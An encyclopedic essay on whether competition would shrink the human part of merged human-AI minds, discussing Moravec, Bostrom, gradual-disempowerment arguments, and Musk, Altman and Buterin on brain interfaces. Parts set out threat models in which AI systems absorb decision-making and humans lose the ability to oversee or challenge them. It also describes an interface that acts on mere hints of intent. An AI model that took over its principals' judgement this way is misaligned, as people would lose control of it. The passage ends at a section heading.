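# Competitive pressure on the biological part of merged human and AI minds

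## Merged minds and the limits of neurons

Some people, most famously Elon Musk, expect humans to keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI) by merging with it, through brain implants or ever closer reliance on AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have put forward different versions of an argument that competition would continue after the merger and put the biological brain at a disadvantage. Neurons are slow, and people get tired. If two merged people compete for the same customers or money, the one who leaves less of the thinking to neurons should win. If the contest repeats for long enough, the human part of every survivor would end up doing almost nothing. Whether that follows depends on biology, economics, law and what people turn out to want.

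### From assistant to implant

A merged mind is a person and one or more AI components that work so closely together that they act as one agent and other people judge them as one. In a weak case, a lawyer signs a brief that an AI system drafted, and the court holds her responsible for all of it, regardless of which sentences she wrote. A stronger case is someone whose AI agents answer her mail, make purchases and negotiate for her all day. The strongest is a person with a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it, through which an AI system takes part in her thinking. This definition does not require the parts to share a consciousness.

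The near end of the range is already common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* series that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Actual use is probably higher, since these figures count only disclosed use.

The far end does not exist yet. Existing implants help people with paralysis. Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to place flexible electrode threads in the brain, and its software turns the neural activity behind an intended movement into computer commands. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting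 Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink counts "30+ participants" so far, that people with the nerve disease ALS may be eligible for the trial, and that the implant remains investigational.

The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, moves a cursor by thought, and Musk sees in him the start of a future in which humans and machines become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. That is a large inference, because the software only decodes where Arbaugh wants the cursor to go and plays no part in the choice. His implant does the work of a hand at about the same speed. Several participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second of an able-bodied person using a mouse, according to *Neuralink*, a digest of the company's posts by the French enthusiast site Tesla Mag. That is close to the 10 bits per second that two Caltech neuroscientists estimate for human behaviour in general, as Neith explains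 in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

Physical closeness between a person and a machine is therefore a poor guide to how much of the thinking the person still does. An implant user who chooses every move in a chess game does nearly all of it, while an office worker without an implant may do almost none if she forwards whatever the chatbot writes.

### Three measures of the human part

The biological share is the part of a merged mind's work that the brain does. One can measure it by how much of the computation the brain does, which decisions it changes, or how much value it adds, and these measures can give very different results.

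Suppose an investor's AI system proposes 1,000 trades in a day. She spends ten seconds on each, which takes just under three hours in total. She changes 5 and lets the rest go through. Her share of the decisions, measured by how many she changed, is 0.5%.

The brain's share of a merged mind is very uncertain when measured by computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations per second (simple arithmetic on pairs of numbers) would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. The chip analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> such operations per second at very low precision. If the investor's AI system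 keeps one Rubin chip busy while she reads, her brain does just under 3% of the computing by these figures. But Carlsmith finds estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and over that range her share runs from 0.03% to 74%. The comparison is also rough because Rubin's four-bit arithmetic is cruder than the estimates assume, and a good part of her brain is busy with sight and posture. Carlsmith warns, too, that his figure is for what would suffice to match the brain's performance, not for what the brain "equals".

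Measuring her share by value gives a third answer. Suppose the day's trades earn $100,000 and would have earned $60,000 without her five changes. She has added $40,000, or 40% of the total. Her share would be zero if her changes had made no difference and negative if they had lost money, which neither of the other measures can show.

Value matters most directly to competition of the three, because a rival wins by getting better results, not by computing more. It is also the hardest to observe. An investor can look up what the five original trades would have earned, but a manager who rewrites an AI system's letter to a client can never find out how much business the first draft would have brought in.

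Measuring the value of the brain's contribution also identifies the vestigial human, who is at the centre of the dispute. She is still present in a merged mind, but her brain no longer makes a useful difference to what it does. Counting the decisions a person changes can give the wrong answer in both directions. A vestigial human may change decisions every day without improving them. Another person may change nothing for a month because the system is good and she has checked it carefully. She is not vestigial, because she would have caught a bad trade. From the outside, her month looks the same as a month of deferral, in which a person lets the AI component decide without checking or changing its answer.

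### Dilution and displacement

A biological share can fall for two quite different reasons. In dilution, the AI part grows while the brain does as much as before. In displacement, the AI part takes over work that the brain used to do. The investor's next year could go either way, or neither:

| | Trades proposed per day | Trades she changes | Her share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
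| Next year, dilution | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Next year, displacement | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Next year, she does more | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

Her share falls in all three futures, most steeply under dilution, but the amount she contributes falls only under displacement. In the last row, that amount quadruples.

Dilution by computation is well under way. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, while brains have not grown. If a merged mind starts with half its computation in the brain and its AI part triples every year, the brain's share falls to a quarter after one year and a tenth after two, even though the person thinks as hard as before. Such a figure doesn't prove that humans are fading out, because adding chips is enough to produce it.

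Still, enough dilution can cause displacement. If the investor spent ten seconds reading each trade, 10,000 trades a day would take her almost 28 hours. She has to check a sample, have another AI system check them, or defer to the AI.

### Slow cells and tired people

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) took slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy, and applied increasing current to 92 cells of a fast-firing type until the pulses collapsed. The cells' maximum rate averaged 338 pulses per second over half a second, or 453 per second when calculated from the shortest gap between two pulses. These are peak rates under a laboratory current, and most neurons in a working brain fire far less often. Rubin's clock ticks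 2.38 billion times a second, compared with 1.90 billion for Blackwell, the previous generation. Rubin's clock therefore ticks about seven million times for each pulse of a neuron firing at 338 pulses per second.

The pulses also travel slowly. For *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) studied 74 epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, stimulating one spot and timing the response at others. In adults, signals travelled at 3 to 6 metres per second on the long tracts and 2 to 3 on the short ones, with typical delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Signals in thin cortical fibres without an insulating sheath travel at only about 0.2 metres per second, a figure that *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice, uses for comparison. Light in an optical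 fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it could go most of the way from London to New York in the 25 milliseconds that a signal typically takes to get from one region of the cortex to another.

A person takes roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button when a lamp lights up, including the time needed by the eye and the muscles, while automated trading systems respond to a price change in microseconds.

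The biological part of a merged mind also works limited hours. Someone with a 40-hour week works 24% of the time and sleeps for about a third of it. During the 128 hours when she isn't working, the AI part of her merged mind is either idle or acting without her. Her attention also declines towards the end of a long shift, and more so after a bad night's sleep. Data centre outages can interrupt an AI system, but it is no worse at its job at five in the afternoon than at nine in the morning.

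The inability to copy a trained brain may matter more than any of this. A trained AI system is a large file of numbers, which its owner can load onto a thousand chips as soon as she has them. A surgeon's thirty years of learning are stored in the strengths of her synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) repeats the textbook figures of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in a brain, and no instrument can read their strengths out of a living person. In 2024, neuroscientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, and a map of its wiring alone would not give the synapse strengths. So a firm can double its AI component by buying hardware, but to get a second surgeon as good as its best one, it has to find her or train her from the start.

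### What the speed comparison leaves out

Comparing a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate overstates the chip's advantage, because the brain can do far more operations at once. Rubin multiplies and adds about seven million pairs of numbers per clock cycle, according to the specifications that Chu and colleagues list. A brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses that can all work at once, more than ten million times as many. This roughly cancels the chip's advantage in speed, though the comparison is unreliable because a synapse is not a multiplier. Still, it makes it less surprising that a brain of 338-pulse neurons and a chip with a two-gigahertz clock come within a factor of 35 of each other in computing power, on Carlsmith's central figure. Large AI models are also much slower than their chips' clock speeds suggest, because one that reasons at length can spend minutes on a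 hard question.

Energy efficiency is the advantage usually claimed for the brain. It runs on about 20 watts, while a Rubin chip draws up to 2,300. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, it performs about three times as many operations per watt as the chip. At the low end of Carlsmith's range the chip is about thirty times more efficient, and at the high end the brain is more than three hundred times more efficient. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than chips may be true, but it depends on how much computation the brain does, which neuroscience has not settled.

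A slow component delays a fast one only when the fast one must wait for it, so it can still be worth having. If the investor must approve every trade, the ten seconds she takes will let a rival who skips approval trade first. If she instead decides each morning which risks to take and reads the results at night, the AI system can trade at full speed all day while her judgement still shapes every trade. Company boards govern in much the same way, meeting a few times a year to oversee staff who make decisions by the minute. Whether the brain is worth keeping then depends on what it contributes and whether a competitor could get the same thing from a machine for less.

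### Five positions

People who accept all the figures above still disagree about what they imply. The selection argument is that merged minds that hand more work to the AI part gain resources faster and so become a larger share of the population, until most of the people in them are vestigial. Supporters of merger answer that close connection to AI improves a person's abilities enough for her to keep competing with AI systems that have no human part. Others appeal to comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other output to do a task, so a brain could keep some of the work even if AI were better at all of it. The demand argument is that buyers, patients and voters will still want a person's judgement for its own sake, and will accept higher prices or lower quality to get it. Advocates of collective restraint accept that unchecked competition might well eliminate the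 brain's role, and want laws, treaties and professional rules to prevent this.

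## The argument that competition shrinks the human part

Moravec (1992) gave an early version of the selection argument in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. It describes a distant future in which machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Programs as clever as people live there beside human minds that have left their bodies and moved into the machines. Every mind has to pay for the memory space and computing cycles it needs to live by selling its work, which may be engineering, banking, deal-making or art. Minds that earn less than they cost to run shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures. Moravec thinks the nearest thing to this today is the growth and break-up of corporations.

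### The price of a simulated body

A human mind in this market must pay for a simulated body and surroundings, which an AI of the same intelligence can do without. According to Moravec, a person in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so a mind that grew up in a body needs the simulation to stay sane. He estimates that the brain would fit in under 10<sup>15</sup> bits. If the body and its surroundings take a thousand times as much, the human needs about 10<sup>18</sup> bits. If memory were the only cost, the human would pay roughly a thousand times as much rent as the AI to do the same work.

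She is also clumsy at the work. The network has to show her each piece of data as something physical, such as a book or a pile of coins, and her mind then has to turn the picture back into the original abstraction. Moravec compares her to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

To compete, she first replaces the body simulation, and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that give her about the same experience. Her costs fall, but the AIs still do better because they handle data in ways that suit the task. So she is tempted to replace some of her innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, and then to replace more. Moravec is sure that the resulting mind, though it may be wonderful, is no longer human. He makes an exception for a few people who might earn a living from "human-flavored art".

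Each purchase she makes in this story is voluntary and probably sensible. Nobody takes anything from her, and she (or her successor) stays in business throughout, but the purchases displace the human part of her mind from within.

In Moravec's scenario, however, people replace their brain tissue with electronics as it fails with age, before competition begins, so competition acts only on the human design of the mind. His argument therefore applies to a living brain by analogy: the brain, like the body simulation, is an overhead that a purely artificial rival doesn't have. The analogy works well for sleep, fatigue and the need for a salary. It works less well for buying replacements for parts of the mind, since nobody sells a program that can replace a living brain's sense of grammar. Today, people can hand over whole tasks instead.

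### Outsourcers and hobbyists

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also begins with uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers. In its first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, researchers learn to isolate single abilities in these minds as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners, so the standard spreads. Competitive uploads then start to rent modules for work they used to do themselves. They give up arithmetic and language, and eventually the decisions about their own lives. A certified "executive-module" scans their goals and makes those decisions for them.

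Some uploads would rather do their own thinking. Bostrom likens them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Uploads that outsource their thinking are more efficient and outcompete these hobbyists over time. The hobbyists matter most to the dispute because they have made no mistake. They like doing the work themselves and accept slower growth as a result.

Bostrom's fear here is the loss of consciousness. A society of modules could be rich and technically brilliant, with nobody in it whose welfare matters. He sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, so a falling biological share wouldn't trouble him in itself. If the AI part of a merged mind were conscious and enjoyed its life, this fear would give him no reason to object to it taking over entirely. People who care about the biological part for its own sake need a further reason, which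 he doesn't give.

In Bostrom's second scenario, all-work-and-no-fun, consciousness survives but fun disappears. The fittest workers are those who work constantly to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output. Humour, friendship, games and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that they will remain advantageous, even as extravagant displays of talent or wealth. He thinks present comforts depend on a temporary mismatch between what people want and what would maximise their offspring. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, as they would if they wanted as many offspring as possible, so for two centuries the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers might double within days, and average income would then fall until they could no longer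 afford to copy themselves so often.

It is less clear whether the workers would be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, notes that selection would probably favour minds that like work, and that such minds would be free of some things that make people unhappy now, such as injury.

The biggest difference between uploads and merged minds is that uploads can be copied whole. A merged person who defers to her AI components can multiply them and her money, but not herself. Selection among merged minds therefore acts first on wealth, market share and influence, and it takes years where Bostrom's uploads might need days. Within each merged mind, though, the two parts change at very different speeds. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) predicts that humans will lose any evolutionary contest with AI systems because people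 use more energy and take so long to raise the next generation, while AI systems can copy themselves almost at once and swap code much as bacteria swap genes. The energy claim is doubtful for a brain that runs on 20 watts, even if the rest of the person also needs food and heating. The claim about generations is hard to dispute, since a merged person can replace her AI part every few months but keeps the same brain for life.

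Bostrom is more cautious than many people who cite him. He says that he is not predicting either scenario, and that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads there by default. He is arguing against the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. He also admits that outsourcing might stop early, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module. The most efficient unit could then be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. He doesn't think we can rely on this, since human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology.

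A footnote connects this caveat to Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on the economics of the firm. Coase asked why firms exist if they could buy everything on the market, and answered that finding suppliers and agreeing terms with them costs money. Delegating within a merged mind also takes time. Someone who would need all morning to explain to her AI system which risks she is willing to accept may do better to choose the investments herself. But her advantage shrinks if the system can learn this by watching her for a year.

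### Organisations that need people less

Employers and governments will put at least as much pressure on a merged mind as rival individuals will. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company raises its profits each time it replaces people, first the inventor with a search algorithm, then the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, the economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

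Alexander raises a good objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every chain of sales should still depend on what people want. People should also ultimately own the companies, however many funds stand in between. He can see people dropping out only by accident. A steel company and a mining-robot company might settle into trading only with each other, or each of a hundred layers of suppliers might slightly misread what the next one wants. He doesn't expect this future anyway, because he thinks superintelligence would transform the world before such an economy could form. His story explains how people could leave production one profitable step at a time much better than it explains how they would stop being customers.

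Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason why people might also lose their influence as customers and citizens. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay workers, who then spend much of it. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate them, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and the government can fund itself by taxing AI profits.

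The argument's evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenues. They need less from their citizens, so they can be less accountable to them. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, and a state with capable AI might need neither.

Competition keeps this process going. Companies with strict human oversight would lose ground to those that cede control to AI systems, and countries that rely on people for defence or regulation would lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can easily rescue another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it even though it no longer depends on them.

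Merged minds would probably join this competition early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. For example, a lawyer who signs whatever her AI assistant drafts may put a more careful lawyer out of business. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what their human members value, economically and culturally important work will drift away from those values too.

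### Four premises

In its strongest form the argument depends on four premises:

1. **Variation.** Merged minds differ in how much they defer, and the differences persist.
2. **Advantage.** Whatever the present level of deferral, deferring a little more brings in more resources, even after the cost of extra mistakes.
3. **Spread.** Merged minds that gain more resources grow faster, or other people imitate them.
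4. **No outside limit.** No law, treaty or professional rule stops the process or takes away the reward.

If all of these conditions hold for long enough, merged minds that defer almost completely to their AI part come to control most of the resources, and most of the people in merged minds are vestigial.

The rival positions all allow for variation among people. Some check everything and others check nothing, and the gap can only widen as AI systems become able to take over more. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists our inability to become mindless outsourcers as one of the constraints that technology may remove. Bostrom considers preventing such outsourcers from arising but rejects this as a solution, because some people alive today would happily outsource their thinking if it paid.

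The argument depends mostly on the advantage premise, which is easy to confuse with a weaker version. Suppose that merged minds that defer on 95% of their decisions earn more than both those that defer on 90% and those that defer on everything. Competition would then push everyone to 95% and no further. The remaining 5% might matter a great deal, as the investor's five changes did, because a rival who had deferred completely would have ended that day $40,000 behind her. Competition would make her vestigial only if the most profitable level of deferral reached 100%.

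AI progress could raise the best AI share to 100%. *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, an early reply to Musk's merger proposal in The Conversation, argues that people may be useful in brain–machine systems at first, but that there may be less reason to include them at all as the technology improves. This assumes that the technology keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption throughout the literature on gradual scenarios, including the work of Kulveit and colleagues. If progress stalled while the best AI share was 95%, people would keep the other 5%.

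The merger, comparative advantage and demand positions all contradict the advantage premise, since each gives a reason why handing over the last of the brain's work would lose more than it gained. Any one of these reasons would stop the process before it produced the vestigial human, if it held in most of the economy and kept holding as AI improved.

Deference to AI can spread by growth or by imitation. With growth alone, the hobbyist carries on as before but becomes a smaller part of the economy, whereas imitation changes her habits, perhaps long before she loses any money. A lawyer who sees her colleagues take on twice as many cases with AI may copy them while her own practice is still solvent. Bostrom similarly expects whole countries to cut back on what they value once they foresee that rivals will overtake them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills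 that AI seems likely to take over, which weakens the human competition before AI can do the work. None of the rival positions depends on denying that deference spreads, though this premise would fail if successful deferrers spent their gains on luxuries instead of reinvesting them.

Only advocates of collective restraint focus on the last premise. Bostrom partly agrees with them. He thinks taxes on outsourcing could work, but only under a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top.

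### Five per cent against ten

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of a lasting advantage can be. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and nobody switches groups. People in the first group keep control of their decisions, and their wealth grows by 5% a year. People in the second defer to their AI components, and theirs grows by 10%. These rates are invented.

| Years | Wealth of those who keep control | Wealth of those who defer | Share held by those who keep control |
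|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 28% |
| 50 | 11 | 117 | 9% |
| 100 | 131 | 13,781 | 1% |

After *t* years the first group's share is 1.05<sup>*t*</sup> / (1.05<sup>*t*</sup> + 1.10<sup>*t*</sup>). The ratio of the deferrers' wealth to the first group's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, or nearly 5%, so it doubles about every fifteen years. A smaller advantage only delays the result. If the deferrers' wealth grew at 5.5% instead of 10%, the first group's share would take about 970 years to fall to 1%.

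The advantage does have to last. If the deferrers' growth dropped to 5% after twenty years, perhaps because they had run out of good investments, the first group would keep 28% forever. A century is a long time for one way of doing business to stay twice as profitable as another, particularly when competitors can see the results and copy it.

People in the first group think no less in year 100 than in year 0, and they are 131 times richer. Their share has fallen because everything around them has grown, which is an economy-wide form of dilution.

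### What a smaller share costs

Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things. One kind of agent may gradually take another kind's resources until the losers die out, as usually happens in biology. Or the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth steadily shrinks. The table describes the second case. If people care only about how much they have, those who keep control are much better off by the end of the century, and their 1% share is not evidence of harm.

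Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists can make more elaborate work and reach more people than ever, even though the cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

When resources are scarce, people whose share of wealth shrinks can also end up with less in absolute terms. Suppose the people who keep control and those who don't spend the same fraction of their wealth on a fixed supply of land. Those who keep control start with half the land, but have 9% after 50 years and 1% after 100. Their money buys far more of anything factories or computers can mass-produce, but less and less land. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about energy and raw materials, and can imagine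 a world in which entertainment is nearly free and necessities are unaffordable.

Bostrom doubts that the slower group could hold on to its property. The faster one might rob it openly or get governments to pass laws in its own favour. After a century in the example, 1% of the deferrers' wealth exceeds everything the others own. The deferrers could do damage without being especially hostile, just by lobbying for a rule that suited them. Either group could rob the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive one to gain on balance.

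He then concedes that a struggle over property need not divide people neatly into outsourcers and hobbyists. Each hobbyist could ally with some outsourcers against others, and if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those who picked the winning one would be safe. Alexander similarly hopes that automated corporations would set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. Neither of them gives much reason to count on these outcomes.

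Bostrom thinks there would be an enormous loss even with perfect property rights. The fast growers would reach unclaimed resources first, above all in space, and use up matter and energy that the slower group could have put to good use. The size of the loss depends on whether the resources run out. At 5% a year, those who keep control would need about 195 years to become as rich as the deferrers are after 100. They lose very little if plenty is still left by then, but waiting gets them nothing if the deferrers have claimed everything. As a rough guess, a commenter on Carlsmith's talk about competition and values puts the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and therefore expects that we would lose roughly 20% of the future's value by failing to restrain pure growth-seekers.

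By Bostrom's own standard, the fast group could even be a benefit. He wants to maximise the total amount that beings with worthwhile lives possess, so he accepts that robots without feelings could do good by enlarging the economy, even as everyone else's share fell.

People can also lose influence while keeping their money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a humanity that stays numerous and prosperous but has no say in where civilisation is going, and points out that this loss is permanent only if no realistic way to restore human influence remains. People often delegate decisions and later take them back, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how they might lose the ability to do so. Institutions come to regard human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more, people get out of practice, and eventually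 nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions, although everyone can still vote. That is plausible for a hospital that has stopped training diagnosticians, but harder to believe of every institution at once, since one that had kept its experts could help the others recover.

The hobbyist in Bostrom's scenario may also be able to keep up by doing her own thinking at home and investing her savings in companies that deferrers run. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes the labour that gets something done from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard to protect her children supplies the values and none of the labour. Carlsmith expects biological human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in almost every kind of work, but thinks human values might still direct the AI systems that replace it. The hobbyist's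 brain would then add nothing to her income but would still decide what it was for, so she would not be vestigial.

Her position depends on the assumption that someone with good values can gather resources exactly as their most ruthless rival does and differ only in how they use them at the end. Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, and he thinks it may well be false. Someone with good values might refuse to lie or steal, or might have frail biological people to protect. They might also face rivals that Carlsmith calls locusts, which want only to grow and so have nothing to save their resources for. The hobbyist kept control so that she could have a certain life, and she wants to spend some of her money on it. If she earns 10% a year and spends half of it, her wealth grows by 5% a year, just as it did when she made all her own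 decisions.

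## The case that merging keeps people competitive

Advocates of merger argue that people should connect themselves to AI instead of competing with it. They often claim both that a close enough connection will save people from irrelevance and that nobody loses anything if the biological part of a merged mind becomes tiny, because the artificial part is human too. Either claim could be true without the other. A person might lose every contract even if her biological brain does half the thinking in her merged mind, or get everything she wants when it does only a billionth.

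### Musk and Altman on irrelevance

Musk recalls in Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, so that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left. He thinks the same could happen to us. When he revealed his role in Neuralink in 2017, he saw enhancement as humanity's only alternative to elimination by its own inventions, according to Project Syndicate's *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?* He expects even a benign AI to leave people behind, but *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that a fast interface would give them "the option to go along for the ride".

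Musk mostly blames slow communication. Ma (2024) reports in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that Neuralink's long-term goal is to improve the symbiosis of humans and AI by letting people communicate at higher volume. Musk also hopes that symbiosis will spread intelligence widely, so that nobody has a monopoly on it. Whether it does depends on who owns the AI that people connect to. If a million people with implants rent the same company's model, the company can still raise the price or change the model.

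Merging with AI to go along for the ride is a modest ambition, because it wouldn't give people control over where AI goes. A chimpanzee wired to an engineer would get a bigger forest only if the engineer cared what it wanted. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview, Musk says he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to have lost control in ten. MyJoyOnline reports that he now advises people to "enjoy the ride" because he thinks abundance for all is the most likely outcome and that he couldn't stop AI progress if he wanted to.

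If people have only ten years, as that forecast suggests, delays in developing implants matter much more. Musk once hoped that paralysed people would have Neuralink's device by the end of 2020, but the first recipient, Arbaugh, got his in January 2024, about three years later.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, worries more about conflict than about speed. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans may be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. He counts both brain electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merger, and he thought the process had begun a few years earlier.

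His evidence that the merger had begun conflicts with his hopes for it, because in his examples the artificial part directs the human part. He writes that phones tell us what to do, that social media feeds determine how we feel, and that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms. Merging also wouldn't give everyone the same aims. Two companies full of merged people could compete as hard as any others, and somebody could still build an AI with no human part.

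The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises the habit of describing merger as both inevitable and a contest for survival. Altman does write that the process probably cannot be stopped. If so, the useful question is what kind of merger people should want, which his essay does not answer. He has since become calmer about it, writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" (TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*). In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with his earlier writing. The two are compatible if augmentation is a gentler name for the merge, but an employer can use the same tool to make a worker more productive or to replace her.

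### An interface that guesses

Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, a research company that announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Press reports disagree about OpenAI's role in the funding. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that OpenAI led the round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) states only that OpenAI is "participating" and gives no amount. It describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity".

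Another co-founder, Alex Blania, explains his motives in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*. He thinks a device that helps people imagine and understand more is as important as artificial general intelligence, because it would make the technology meaningful to us. This hope is about what life would be like, and it doesn't depend on merged people being able to earn a living. Other people in Silicon Valley do have competition in mind. They expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

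Merge Labs hopes to read activity across most of the brain with ultrasound, after adding proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. Blania expects this to take many years. Delivering the proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain.

The software in this plan is more directly relevant to the biological share than the ultrasound is. OpenAI wants AI operating systems that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". The noisier the signal, the more such a system has to guess. Suppose a purchasing manager has a passing thought that a supplier is expensive, and her AI system finds a cheaper one, negotiates and signs a contract before she has thought any further. She may be delighted with the result, but the system made the decision from a hint, and it will need smaller hints as it gets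 better at guessing. An interface built to carry out her wishes could in this way replace her judgement without her ever choosing to defer to it.

### Buterin's shorter loop

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a more careful argument in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks that only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from building a superintelligent AI, so eventually someone will build one that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. He argues that people using tools with their hands could not compete with it. Brain–computer interfaces would cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and let humans keep "meaningful agency" over the world, as FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* (2023) summarises his view.

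Some invented timings show how much a better interface would help. Suppose a person needs four seconds to type a question and read the reply, and a quarter of a second to decide. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, those 4.25 seconds are as long as 71 minutes are to her. A perfect interface would remove the typing and reading and cut the wait to about four minutes, but the wait shrinks this much only because her decision is so quick. If she needs ten seconds to think, the AI waits nearly three hours with the interface and nearly four without it. Buterin's proposal goes beyond interfaces, with later steps of improving the brain through biology and, eventually, uploading.

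He is also more open about the risks than most advocates. He considers augmentation tied closely to its users safer than autonomous AI, but fears that it could be irreversible and could give more power to people who are already powerful. He would therefore like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, CryptoSlate reports.

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin criticised a developer's AI agent project because it would lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him as writing that today this means generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people. If he is right, consulting people frequently makes a product better, and competition should reward it. That would contradict the advantage premise, at least while AI systems left alone keep making things nobody needs.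 In May he discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems again, in the conversation *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suspects that merging with AI is a "vain hope".

### A thousandth of the mind

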